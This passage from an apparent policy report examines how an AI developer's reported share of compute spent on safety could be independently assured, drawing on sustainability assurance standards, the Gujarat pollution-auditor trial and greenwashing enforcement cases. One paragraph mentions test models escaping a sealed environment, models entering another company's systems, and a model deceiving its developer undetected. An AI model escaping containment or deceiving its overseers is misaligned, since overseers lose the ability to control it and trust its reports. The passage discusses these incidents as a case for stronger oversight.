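The successful rules also covered things that outsiders could check. Inspectors went into the mines, and verifiers checked European emissions. Downar and colleagues note that emissions are unusual among ESG subjects because companies can measure them physically, whereas good labour practices, for example, have no accepted measure. Safety spending can't be measured physically either, and when the money is spent inside the company, it leaves no record outside it.

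Investor pressure could even discourage safety spending. Mutual funds sold shares in mining companies after filings disclosed serious safety breaches, so in that case investor pressure favored safety. But in India, investors valued companies less when they learned of compulsory social spending, because they saw it as a cost. If an AI developer had to disclose the share of its spending that goes to safety in a financial filing, some shareholders might ask why it was higher than a competitor's.

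Comparison between competitors carries the same risk. In Tomar's study, carbon-intensive sites could learn from cleaner ones, and clean sites had little reason to become dirtier. But a developer that discovers it spends twice as much on safety as its rivals has a reason to cut back, since it could spend the money on improving its product.

The closest AI equivalent to an injury figure would be a count of incidents, such as test models escaping from a sealed environment. Readers agree that fewer incidents are better, and an outside victim can confirm some of them, as Hugging Face could after OpenAI's models entered its systems. But a low count is good news only if the developer is looking hard for incidents because, unlike an injury that the miner knows about, a model's deception of its developer goes uncounted if it succeeds.

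## Assurance standards and what studies of auditors found

To check a developer's safety share, someone has to go inside the company and read its logs. Assurance practitioners do similar work for sustainability reports and have had written standards for it since 2003. The standards cover how to test a figure, but they can't remove a practitioner's reluctance to report bad news about a paying client. Four economists tackled that reluctance in a rare randomised trial of auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

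### From AA1000AS to ISSA 5000

AccountAbility, a consultancy that also writes standards, published the AA1000 Assurance Standard (AA1000AS) in 2003. That version was based on the principles of inclusivity, materiality, completeness and responsiveness (AccountAbility, 2008). A practitioner who follows them asks whether the company has involved the people it affects, reported what matters to them and responded to their concerns. Also in 2003, the IAASB approved ISAE 3000, which covers checks on almost anything except past financial statements (IAASB, 2003). A practitioner using ISAE 3000 tests the company's information against the criteria the company used to prepare it.

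AA1000AS gives a practitioner more reason than ISAE 3000 does to ask what a report has left out, such as the spills and lawsuits that Boiral found missing. ISAE 3000 is better suited to checking a single number, such as a safety share. The Journal of Accountancy described a large number of early verifications that did not formally comply with any one standard.

AccountAbility released a third version of its standard in 2020, which only providers it has licensed can use. The standard's levels of assurance are "high" and "moderate" instead of "reasonable" and "limited", so readers can't assume that two similar-looking statements rest on the same amount of work.

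In 2012 the IAASB added ISAE 3410, a standard for greenhouse-gas statements. Companies seldom measure these emissions directly. A haulage company, for example, multiplies the litres of diesel it bought by about 2.7 kilograms of carbon dioxide per litre, and the practitioner checks the fuel invoices and the conversion factor. Calculating a safety share requires a similar factor to convert hours on old chips into hours on new ones, but a practitioner can't use a conversion factor to determine whether a job was safety work.

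ISSA 5000, which the IAASB issued in November 2024, replaces both of the board's older standards for sustainability work. According to the IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance* (2025), the new standard applies to periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026, and ISAE 3410 lapses at the same time. For most companies the first full year under it will be 2027, so it is too early to know whether the standard improves assurance.

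The IAASB's *Understanding the International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000* lists 24 jurisdictions that had adopted the standard or an equivalent by September 2026, in some cases only for voluntary engagements. They include Britain, Canada, Japan and Brazil. The United States, where most frontier developers are based, has not adopted it. American practitioners use the attestation standards of the AICPA, an accountants' institute, which is working to align them with ISSA 5000. A safety share that a developer publishes on its own might not count as sustainability information, but a practitioner could still assure it under ISAE 3000, and the work would be much the same.

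Both accountants and non-accountants can use ISSA 5000. The Australian version, the AUASB's *ASSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025), requires practitioners to follow rules on ethics and quality control at least as demanding as those for accountants. Practitioners may normally presume that criteria are suitable if a law or a recognised standard-setter established them through a transparent process, but not if the company developed them itself. No recognised body has defined a safety share, so the practitioner would have to assess whether the developer's own definition is suitable.

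### How many companies obtain assurance

The International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) and two other accounting organizations review the reports of 1,400 large companies in 22 jurisdictions each year. *Onset of Mandatory Sustainability Requirements Begins to Impact Global Reporting* (IFAC, 2026) gives the worldwide results for 2024, and *ESG Assurance Practices Continue to Evolve* (Morrison, 2026) adds the American results.

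| Large companies in 2024 | All 22 jurisdictions | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Published some sustainability information | 97% | 95% |
| Of those, obtained assurance on at least some of it | 75% | 88% |
| Assurance engagements at the limited level | 83% | 99% |
| Assurance reports that came from audit firms | 59% | 32% |

The worldwide assurance rate was only 51% in 2019. But a company counts towards the 75% if a practitioner checked any of its information, even a single number. IFAC found that greenhouse-gas emissions were the category most often checked in 2023.

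Audit firms used to give limited assurance far more often than other providers did. IFAC (2023) reports that 97% of audit firms' engagements in 2021 were limited, compared with 58% of other providers' engagements. Accountants may be more careful about positive opinions because clients' investors can sue them, or other providers may call a check "reasonable" after less work. National habits seem to matter too, since nearly all engagements in the United States are limited even though audit firms do less than a third of them. The OECD hopes that wider adoption of ISSA 5000 will at least give "limited" a common meaning.

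The EU had planned to move companies from limited to reasonable assurance. Its 2022 directive empowered the European Commission to adopt standards for reasonable assurance by October 2028 if a study showed that this was feasible for auditors and companies. *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026) removed that step to avoid raising companies' costs, and postponed the standards for limited assurance from October 2026 to July 2027. The directive also made it easier for audit firms to get approval for assurance work. California still plans to require reasonable assurance of direct emissions and emissions from purchased energy, starting in 2030.

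The EU's concern about cost applies much less to a safety share, which is a single ratio, than to a report with hundreds of data points.

### Checking a 6% safety share

Suppose a developer reports that 6% of its R&D compute went to safety last quarter and hires a practitioner to check the figure.

The practitioner begins with the criteria, which have to state what counts as safety, how to treat mixed-purpose work and how to compare different chips. To test the definition, the practitioner can give fifty job descriptions to two researchers who haven't seen the developer's labels. If they agree on 48, the definition is usable, but if they agree on only 35, the developer has to tighten its rules before any checking can make the figure reliable. The practitioner also decides how large an error would matter to readers. We assume 0.6 percentage points here, a tenth of the reported share.

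The practitioner next checks the reporting boundary. A developer with 50,000 chips has about 109 million chip-hours available in a 91-day quarter. If its logs account for only 92 million, the practitioner asks for evidence that the other 17 million were idle time or repairs. Rented chips need a different test, because the practitioner can't use a developer's own list of data centres to find one that it left off. The practitioner can search the company's payments for cloud providers that aren't on the list.

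The practitioner then traces individual workloads, which are single computing jobs such as a training run or a batch of tests. The scheduler's log automatically records the chips and hours each job used, and the practitioner compares this record with the reported amount. The practitioner also reviews the approval memo and the code and talks to the researcher to help determine what the job was for.

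A developer may run many thousands of workloads in a quarter, so the practitioner takes a sample of 300 from those labelled safety. Each workload's chance of selection is proportional to its compute. Suppose that 15 of the 300 turn out not to be safety work:

error rate = 15 ÷ 300 = 5%

margin = 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 300) ≈ 2.5 percentage points

The practitioner can be about 95% confident that between 2.5% and 7.5% of the compute labelled safety is mislabelled. The mislabelled jobs are still R&D, so the denominator doesn't change, and the best estimate of the safety share is 6% × 0.95, or 5.7%, with a range of roughly 5.55% to 5.85%. The likely overstatement is well under 0.6 points, so the practitioner would probably accept the figure after asking the developer to correct the 15 known errors.

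Jobs should be sampled in proportion to their compute because a few jobs can account for most of the total. If one training run used a fifth of the safety compute and there were 5,000 safety jobs, a sample of 300 that gave every job the same chance would have only a 6% chance of including that run. Sampling by compute makes its selection almost certain. With this method, 15 errors in a sample of 300 also give an estimated error rate of 5% of the compute, with no adjustment for the size of the jobs.

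The pattern of errors matters as well as their number. Fifteen scattered mistakes suggest carelessness, but if all 15 came from one product team that changed its labels in the last week of the quarter, the practitioner would have to investigate that team before reaching any conclusion.

### Safety work under other labels

Auditors who sample jobs labelled safety can find some that were mislabelled, but they will miss safety work that the developer filed under something else. Financial auditors deal with a similar problem when they look for unpaid bills that a company hasn't recorded, so they start from later payments or suppliers' statements and check whether the bills appear in the accounts.

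For a safety share, the practitioner would draw another 300 workloads from the 94% of compute that has other labels. If 3 of them (1%) are safety research, that adds 0.94 units for every 100 units of R&D compute and raises the estimated share from 5.7% to about 6.6%. A 1% error rate in the larger pool changes the estimate about three times as much as a 5% error rate in the smaller one.

The result is also much less precise. With only three errors in 300, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 2.9%, which puts the safety share between about 5.9% and 8.4%. Matching the first sample's margin would take about 15,000 workloads. The practitioner could save effort by concentrating on teams whose staff also work on safety, where most of the missing work is likely to be.

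A minimum share is therefore much easier to check than an exact one. The sample of safety jobs and the boundary test would together support a statement that the developer's share was "at least 5.5%". Like the label "at least six apples" on Grossman's box, this statement may be enough for readers worried about exaggeration.

After testing on this scale, the practitioner could give reasonable assurance. Limited assurance might involve only interviews, a comparison with the previous quarter and perhaps 30 traced workloads. Even if all 30 were correct, the true error rate could still be nearly 10%.

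If the developer refuses access to the logs and the practitioner cannot obtain enough assurance without them, the standard requires the practitioner to qualify the conclusion, decline to give one or withdraw. The amended EU rules sensibly let companies leave trade secrets out of their reports but make the omissions subject to assurance, so a practitioner can judge whether the reason is genuine. Anthropic, by contrast, had the final say over METR's redactions.

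### The Gujarat trial

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court introduced yearly audits for plants with high pollution potential. Each plant chose and paid an auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the state regulator. No audit firm could serve a plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper one at a textile mill cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

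Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system during 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, of which they randomly placed 233 under the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
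- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also carried out back-checks at plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with actual pollution in both groups.

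| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' soot and dust readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of "within the limit" results in audits over back-checks, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for soot and dust, but 59% of the back-check readings were above it. Auditors had mostly made up their readings, which clustered just below the limit. The back-check readings did not cluster there, as they would have if plants had been spending just enough on filters to comply. Auditors even reported figures just under the limit for some very clean plants, apparently because making up a number was cheaper than measuring.

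The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. It didn't eliminate them, as the 39% in the table shows.

Plants responded by polluting less. In a survey about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the economists' own research network, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction came from water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The result is also influenced by a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

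The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. The regulator's penalties explain this, since plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

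About 30% of plants in each group filed no audit report in a typical year, although the regulator could legally close them for this. The researchers suspect that the dirtiest plants were the most likely to skip the audit under the old system, and honest auditors can't help much if the companies with the most to hide can avoid being audited.

### Which part of the reform worked

The researchers couldn't fully answer this from the trial because every plant under the new system got the whole package. Their sample of 473 plants was too small to test each part separately, but they did find some clues.

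Nine audit firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked under both systems at the same time. These firms reported more pollution at plants under the new system than at their other clients. The improvement therefore didn't come from recruiting more honest auditors. Extra income alone can't explain it either, since each firm had that money whichever plant it was visiting.

The evidence for the accuracy bonus is suggestive. Reported pollution at plants under the new system declined during the first year, as the plants cleaned up, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. Plants under the old system showed no similar pattern. However, the researchers also reassigned the auditors at the same time, and the mix of participating firms changed, so the bonus may not explain the whole jump.

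The back-checks probably mattered too. Auditors under the old system became more accurate after a back-check at one of their clients, even though their pay did not depend on it. The researchers call this evidence tentative.

The case for random assignment and central payment rests on reasoning. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win business, even with a flat fee. If nobody rechecked the readings, an auditor could keep the higher fee and invent the numbers as before, or take a bribe from the plant. And an auditor whose fee doesn't cover the measurements can't keep doing them honestly for long. This reasoning is convincing, and it implies that a reformer who adopts only one part, such as a central fund, can't expect the results of the full package.

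Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and that the benefit of cleaner air and water was about $7,300, but they stress that both numbers depend on strong assumptions. They also warn that back-checkers might start colluding with auditors after more than two years. The regulator found the evidence convincing enough to reform the system across the state. Since 2015 its software has assigned auditors at random, so neither officials nor plants can choose them, and plants pay a fixed price.

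### Whether assured sustainability reports are more accurate

No comparable trial exists for sustainability reports. Researchers have mostly compared companies that bought assurance with companies that didn't, and the two groups also differ in other ways. Simnett, Vanstraelen and Chua (2009) studied 2,113 companies that had published sustainability reports, across 31 countries. They found that larger companies, and those in industries such as mining and utilities, were more likely to buy assurance.

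This self-selection could bias a comparison in either direction. A company with good records can pass a check cheaply, so it has more reason to pay for one, and assurance may appear to have improved a report that would have been accurate anyway. But a company with a poor reputation may also buy assurance because people doubt its figures. If its report still contains more errors than average, assurance will look useless even if the practitioner removed half of the original errors.

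Moroney, Windsor and Aw (2012) scored the environmental disclosures of large Australian companies and found higher scores among companies that had their disclosures assured. Scores did not differ clearly between companies that used accountants and those that used consultants. The score measured how much relevant detail a company disclosed, so a high score does not show that the disclosure was accurate.

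Corrections to earlier figures come closer to measuring accuracy. Ballou, Chen and colleagues (2018) found that companies with assurance were more likely to restate numbers from previous reports, and interpreted this as a sign that practitioners were finding mistakes. That is plausible, because errors can remain indefinitely if nobody checks for them. But a company that often changes its methods would also restate its figures often, and the number of corrections doesn't measure how many errors remain.

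Boiral's findings are less encouraging. Most of those reports had passed assurance despite their omissions, though the practitioners may have correctly checked the figures they were asked to check.

New legal requirements could provide better evidence, because they force assurance on companies that would not have chosen it. The Journal of Accountancy's *Standardization of sustainability reporting improves, but obstacles remain* reports that the assurance rate among large Turkish companies rose from 67% to 86% in 2024. The sample was 50 companies, so the increase represents only nine or ten companies. Turkey also introduced the ISSB's reporting standards that year, so it would be hard to separate the effect of assurance from that of the new standards.

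Evidence from credit ratings supports the worry about who pays. Strobl and Xia (2011), as summarised by Duflo and colleagues, compared the ratings that two agencies gave the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was larger when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. Since both agencies rated the same companies, differences between companies can't easily explain the gap.

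Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at supplier factories in 66 countries. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit and when they had inspected the factory before. Some of those factories may have had better conditions, but auditors' dependence on clients would produce the same result.

### Who could assure a safety share

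Few people have both kinds of skill needed to check a safety share. ISSA 5000 distinguishes skill in assurance, such as gathering and weighing evidence, from expertise in the subject. An accountant can reconcile chip-hours with cloud bills but may not be able to tell whether an experiment on a model's reasoning was meant to make it safer or more capable. An AI researcher, who can make that judgment, may never have designed an audit sample or tested a company's records for gaps.

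A joint team is the obvious solution, and the standard allows practitioners to use outside experts. But researchers without a stake in the result are hard to find. Most people who understand frontier training runs work for a developer, used to work for one and may still own its shares, or hope to be hired by one. Banning recent employees and shareholders would help, but it would also shrink the pool of experts.

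AI models could do much of the reading. A model that classified all the developer's workloads would make it practical to search the 94% of compute with other labels, and people would need to check only a sample of its decisions. The practitioner should avoid using the developer's own model, because its classifications might reflect the developer's view of what counts as safety. A model with downloadable weights could run inside the company without sending the company's secrets to a rival.

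The large audit firms have the staff and the quality controls, but their independence is doubtful. PwC became a reseller of OpenAI's business product in 2024, and Deloitte announced in 2025 that it would offer Anthropic's Claude to more than 470,000 employees. A developer's financial auditor would already know its cloud bills and research expenses, and IFAC found that companies with assured sustainability information in their annual reports overwhelmingly have their financial auditor assure it. But a financial auditor that displeases the developer could lose the audit fee as well as the smaller assurance fee. Engineering and certification firms, which do most sustainability assurance in the United States, have the same conflict of interest when the client pays them, as the false certification of Vale's dam in Brazil showed.

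Evaluators such as METR know the subject much better, but they depend on developers for access. The engineering colleges in Gujarat were more independent. They were qualified to audit a different class of plant and could never work for the plants they rechecked, so they had no future business to gain by pleasing them. A university group could recheck safety shares in the same way if it accepted no money, free computing or access to unreleased models from developers.

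Random assignment would be harder for AI because perhaps half a dozen organisations could check a frontier developer's compute, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial. Assigning auditors at random, even from a pool of six, would still stop developers from choosing the most lenient one. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books. Such assignments would suit AI developers and limit how many outsiders see their secrets.

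The accuracy bonus is the part of the Gujarat system least suited to auditing AI safety work. A back-checker who measures the same chimney should get nearly the same reading, so a large gap suggests that the auditor cheated or was careless. But two competent people can disagree about whether a training run was safety work, and a bonus for matching the back-checker would reward auditors for guessing that person's opinion. A fairer system would have two teams classify the same workloads independently, establish how often honest checkers disagree, and investigate an auditor only when their disagreement rate is much higher.

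The Gujarat price gap suggests that a fee too low to cover the work is a simpler warning sign. Tracing 600 workloads at two hours each takes 1,200 hours of skilled work. If an assurance report disclosed the hours spent and the fee, readers could see whether the practitioner had been paid enough to do that work.

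## Enforcement cases against misleading claims

On 26 September 2018 the Brazilian arm of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, certified that a mining dam near the town of Brumadinho was stable. Four months later the dam collapsed and killed 270 people. Its owner, the iron-ore producer Vale, had been telling investors that all its dams were certified stable. US regulators sued Vale over those assurances, and the case is the nearest precedent for action against an AI developer that makes false statements about safety.

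### Vale and the Brumadinho dam

Vale's Brumadinho dam held back tailings, the wet waste left after a mine separates out the ore. Vale's securities traded in New York, so US securities law covered what it told investors. The SEC (2022) charged the company in April 2022 under the law's antifraud and reporting provisions. In its sustainability reports and other filings, Vale had told investors that it followed the "strictest international practices" and that 100% of its dams were certified stable. According to the complaint, Vale had known for years that the Brumadinho dam did not meet international safety standards, and from 2016 it manipulated audits and obtained fraudulent certificates.

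The statement about certificates was accurate in the narrowest sense, because the dam did have them. In Vale's *Clarifications on the Dam I of the Córrego do Feijão Mine* (2019), posted on the day of the collapse, the company pointed to two that TÜV SÜD had issued in June and September 2018. It also described the dam's safety factor as in line with the world's best practice. A safety factor is a simple ratio:

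safety factor = strength of the dam ÷ load on it

Brazilian prosecutors say that TÜV SÜD's engineers calculated a safety factor of 1.09 for Vale's dam in the case where waterlogged tailings suddenly lose their strength. A dam is on the point of failing at 1.0, and experts advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3. In a May 2018 email that investigators later obtained, a TÜV SÜD engineer predicted that the dam would fall short of 1.3 and that Vale would push the firm to sign anyway. Another firm, Tractebel, refused to sign a certificate that September, and Vale got one from TÜV SÜD instead. Bolton and colleagues model borrowers who shop for credit ratings in much the same way.

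TÜV SÜD denies responsibility. According to Claims Journal (2021), the company believes that neither Vale nor its own Brazilian arm broke the local rules then in force. This defence has some basis, because Brazil's technical standard left the minimum for this calculation to the engineers' judgement. A dam calculated at 1.09 would pass if the engineer set the minimum at 1.05 but fail if the minimum were 1.3. If an AI developer announces that its model "passed" a test for dangerous capabilities without publishing the pass mark, readers can't judge what the result means, just as Vale's investors couldn't judge what the dam's certification meant.

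The SEC and Vale settled for $55.9 million in March 2023. SEC's *Brazilian Mining Company to Pay $55.9 Million to Settle Charges* (2023) divides the sum into a $25 million civil penalty and $30.9 million in disgorgement (the return of money gained through the violation) and interest. Vale neither admitted nor denied the claims, and announced that the SEC would not oppose dismissing all claims of fraudulent or reckless intent. The remaining claims didn't require proof of intent, and no court ruled on whether Vale had lied. The case is good evidence that a regulator will treat a safety assurance in a sustainability report like any other statement to investors, but weaker evidence that the regulator would win a trial.

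The Brazilian Report quotes Natalie Unterstell, who runs a policy institute, calling the $55.9 million payment "disproportionately low" for a company with $16.7 billion in annual net profit. At that rate, Vale earned the amount of the payment in about 30 hours. The SEC said Vale had raised at least $1 billion in US debt markets while concealing the danger, and the payment was less than 6% of that. However, Vale paid far more for the collapse itself, including a 2021 settlement with the state of Minas Gerais worth 37.7 billion reais, about $7 billion at the time.

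But Vale incurred all of these costs because the dam failed. If it had held, the false assurances would probably have cost Vale nothing. A manager who put the chance of a collapse at 1% would have calculated the expected cost of the SEC payment as $559,000, far below the cost of shutting a mine, so the penalty would not have met the deterrence condition. If false claims about an AI model's safety tests also come to light only after an accident, penalties of this size won't deter them.

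The case against the certifier, TÜV SÜD, has moved much more slowly. The SEC charged only Vale, but people and municipalities harmed by the collapse sued TÜV SÜD in Munich. Pogust Goodhead's *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026) reports that more than 1,500 claimants are seeking about €600 million. The firm represents them, so its account is partisan. It argues that without a certificate, the authorities would have restricted the mine or evacuated people. After three days of hearings in May 2026, mostly about Brazilian liability law, the court announced that it would call a technical expert and witnesses. Nascimento (2026), in *Engenheiros que atestaram estabilidade de barragem da Vale em Brumadinho serão ouvidos*, reported on 1 December that the engineers who certified the dam would testify in Munich.

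Criminal cases are also open. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse*, Munich prosecutors expect to finish their investigation by early 2027, and in Brazil both companies and 16 individuals are defendants. The SEC settled with Vale in about four years, but nearly eight years have passed without a judgment on TÜV SÜD's liability. The fear of lawsuits may keep auditors honest, as *Does Size Matter?* suggests for financial audits, but one that takes this long is a remote threat to whoever signs the certificate.

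### Procedures that fund managers advertised and skipped

A regulator may need only a company's own files to show that the company skipped a step it had advertised, whereas showing that a dam is unsafe takes engineers. The SEC brought several cases over skipped steps against investment managers, who had learned that clients would pay for funds with an ESG label.

From July 2018 to September 2021, BNY Mellon's investment adviser stated or implied that every investment in certain funds had gone through an ESG quality review. The SEC (2022) found that many had no review score when the funds bought them, including 67 of 185 investments in one fund. SEC staff discovered the problem during an examination, which they can conduct without suspecting wrongdoing. The SEC brought the case under the laws on investment advisers and investment companies, and BNY Mellon paid $1.5 million without admitting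 or denying the findings.

The SEC only had to establish that the 67 companies had no score on the day of purchase, not whether they were good or bad for the environment.

Dates were also decisive in the case against Goldman Sachs. Its asset management arm required staff to fill in an ESG questionnaire about each company before choosing it for a fund. The SEC (2022) found that staff had completed many of the questionnaires after the choice, relying on older research that they had often done differently. For one product, the firm had no written ESG research policy until June 2018. The firm had described its procedures to the funds' trustees and to intermediaries. It paid $4 million. The violation was a failure to follow adequate written procedures, so the SEC did not have to prove that an investor had relied on a false advertisement.

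DWS, the fund manager majority-owned by Deutsche Bank, paid penalties in both the United States and Europe. It had marketed itself as an ESG leader that followed specific policies when choosing investments. Its American subsidiary paid $25 million in a September 2023 settlement, described in the SEC's *Deutsche Bank Subsidiary DWS to Pay $25 Million for Anti-Money Laundering Violations* (2023), but part of this was for an unrelated money-laundering matter. Banking Dive's *DWS to pay $25M to settle SEC's ESG, AML probes* puts the ESG part at $19 million, for failures between August 2018 and late 2021. Orrick's *Bank to pay $25 million to settle alleged misleading ESG claims* (2023) describes the central finding as a failure to implement parts of the advertised policy.

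The D&O Diary's *Deutsche Bank Asset Management Unit Pays €25M Greenwashing Fine* (2025) traces the greenwashing allegations against DWS to August 2021 and to Desiree Fixler, the firm's former sustainability chief. German police and regulators raided DWS's offices the following year. IPE reports that prosecutors had found signs that DWS considered ESG factors in only a minority of investments, contrary to its funds' sales prospectuses. dpa-AFX's *Deutsche-Bank-Tochter zahlt Millionen wegen Greenwashing* (2025) notes that the prosecutors were investigating suspected capital-investment fraud. They fined DWS €25 million in April 2025.

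The German fine against DWS covered language that companies usually consider safe. AFP's *German asset manager DWS fined 25 mn euros for 'greenwashing'* (2025) reports that prosecutors objected to DWS calling itself a "leader" and describing ESG as "an integral part of our DNA", because neither "correspond[ed] to reality". American defendants often escape liability for such phrases by arguing that they are puffery, praise too vague for any reasonable investor to rely on. DWS accepted the fine and admitted that its marketing had sometimes been exuberant. An AI developer that claims to put safety "at the heart of everything we do" can't assume that a German prosecutor would dismiss the phrase as meaningless, at least if internal documents contradict it.

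The Invesco case is the most similar to reporting a safety share because it concerned a percentage. From 2020 to 2022 Invesco, an American fund manager, told clients that between 70% and 94% of its parent company's assets were "ESG integrated". In November 2024 the SEC found that these percentages included a large amount of assets in passive funds, which track an index and did not consider ESG factors. Invesco also had no written policy defining ESG integration. It paid $17.5 million, again without admitting or denying the findings.

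The missing definition did not protect Invesco, although leaving a term undefined usually makes a number harder to disprove. The passive funds fell outside any sensible meaning of the phrase, so the SEC did not need to settle its exact boundary. A developer would be similarly exposed if it counted its customer-service chatbot as safety compute, but not if it counted instruction-following training, because that is mixed-purpose work.

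### Three Australian judgments

American companies usually settle these cases, so judges seldom rule on what a claim means. Australia's Federal Court has decided three cases brought by the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the country's markets regulator.

Vanguard's Australian company told investors that the index tracked by its "Ethically Conscious" bond fund excluded issuers with significant business in fossil fuels and other specified industries. But the research behind the screen did not cover many of the issuers. According to Invezz's *Vanguard fined $9M in Australia's largest greenwashing penalty* (2024), nobody had properly checked 74% of the fund's securities. Vanguard discovered the gap itself and reported it to ASIC in 2021. The Federal Court of Australia (2024) found false or misleading statements in 12 product disclosure documents, on the website, in a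 media release and in an interview.

ASIC (2024) called the resulting A$12.9 million penalty the highest yet for greenwashing. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court fines Vanguard $12.9 million for greenwashing conduct*, the regulator had asked for A$21.6 million, and the court took 25% off for cooperation, which implies a starting point of about A$17.2 million. Vanguard maintained that the errors were unintentional, and the court made no finding that investors had lost money, but neither point was a defence under the ASIC Act. This matters for safety spending because readers misled by a false safety share could rarely show a financial loss.

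Mercer, which runs pension funds, offered "Sustainable Plus" options to members it described as deeply committed to sustainability. It advertised that the options excluded companies involved in alcohol, gambling and carbon-intensive fossil fuels. ASIC compared the claim with the holdings and found 15 alcohol companies, 19 gambling companies and 15 fossil-fuel companies. Mercer admitted the breaches and paid A$11.3 million in August 2024.

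Active Super, another pension fund, contested its case and lost. It had told members that it excluded investments in gambling, coal mining and oil from tar sands, and later in Russia. It held some such investments through pooled funds run by other managers, and argued that its promises covered only shares it held directly. The judge decided that an ordinary reader would not draw that distinction, and in March 2025 the court set a penalty of A$10.5 million. The ruling concerned the reporting boundary, and by the same reasoning a developer that reported a safety share for its "AI research" but left out capability work in a partner's data centre could not rely on a technical reading of that phrase.

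### What made the claims provable

In nearly all of these cases, the regulator could compare a specific statement with a record the company had made for its own use. Many of the claims were also universal, such as those covering every investment or 100% of dams, or excluding all gambling companies. A single counterexample disproves a universal claim, whereas disproving "we consider ESG factors" would require showing that the company never did. AI developers make the same kinds of statements and have comparable records for some of them.

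| Claim that failed | Record that refuted it | Comparable claim by an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| BNY Mellon reviewed every investment | Review scores missing on the purchase date | "We test every model for dangerous capabilities before release" |
| Goldman Sachs staff completed a questionnaire before choosing a company | Dates on the questionnaires | "Our safety board approves each launch in advance" |
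| Up to 94% of Invesco's parent's assets were "ESG integrated" | Holdings in passive funds | "26% of our compute goes to safety" |
| Mercer's options excluded gambling companies | List of shares held | "No model works on our code without a monitor" |

The first two developer claims would be the easiest to test because a release has a public date, and test reports and approvals are normally dated too. To test the compute claim, an investigator would need the job logs and an agreed definition of "safety". The claim about monitors would be false if one training run or one team's agents had gone unmonitored.

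Regulators did not always have to prove that a company intended to mislead. Negligence is enough under several of the provisions the SEC used, and a statement can breach the Australian law even if the speaker didn't know it was misleading. Regulators would have brought fewer cases if they had needed to prove a lie. The SEC dropped its claims about intent in order to settle with Vale.

Regulators first learned of the problems through an examination at BNY Mellon, an insider at DWS, Vanguard's own admission and a dam collapse at Vale. Financial firms expect examiners to read their files, but no agency routinely examines a frontier developer's compute logs. An insider is therefore the most likely source of evidence that a developer's claim is misleading, as with OpenAI's 20% pledge.

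Enforcement also depends on who runs the regulator. Much of this work came from a task force on climate and ESG disclosures, which the SEC created in March 2021 and had disbanded by September 2024. The antifraud laws the task force used remain in force, and investors can sue under some of them without the SEC.

### Consumer law in Europe and Canada

Securities law protects investors, but a company that sells no securities to the public is still covered by consumer law if it misleads its customers. Regulators normally have to prove that a claim is false or misleading, which is slow when the company holds the evidence. The European Union and Canada both tried to reverse this burden by requiring companies to have proof before making a claim.

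A 2020 European Commission study examined 150 environmental claims and judged 53% of them vague, misleading or unfounded. In March 2023 the Commission proposed a Green Claims Directive. Before making an explicit claim such as "packaging made of 30% recycled plastic", a company would have had to gather scientific evidence and have an accredited verifier approve the claim. Businesses objected to the cost and delay, particularly for small firms. In June 2025, shortly before the planned final round of negotiations, the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal. It later said the withdrawal depended on whether the law would cover the smallest companies. Italy dropped its support, the talks stopped, and the proposal has been stalled since.

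A narrower law did pass. The Empowering Consumers for the Green Transition Directive of 2024 amends the EU's general rules on unfair selling, and its provisions have applied since 27 September 2026. It prohibits several practices outright:

- generic claims such as "eco-friendly", unless the company can show recognised excellent environmental performance
- claims that a product is carbon neutral because the company bought offsets, which are credits for emission cuts elsewhere
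- sustainability labels that rest on neither a certification scheme nor a public authority

The directive also allows a company to advertise a future environmental achievement, such as "climate neutral by 2035", only if it has published a detailed and realistic plan with measurable targets and deadlines. An independent expert must check progress regularly, and consumers must have access to the findings. If a similar rule had covered safety pledges in 2023, OpenAI would have had to publish a schedule for providing the 20% of compute it pledged to Superalignment and let an independent expert report each year on how much the team had received. However, the directive covers environmental and social claims about products, so it would be very hard to apply to an AI developer's compute pledge.

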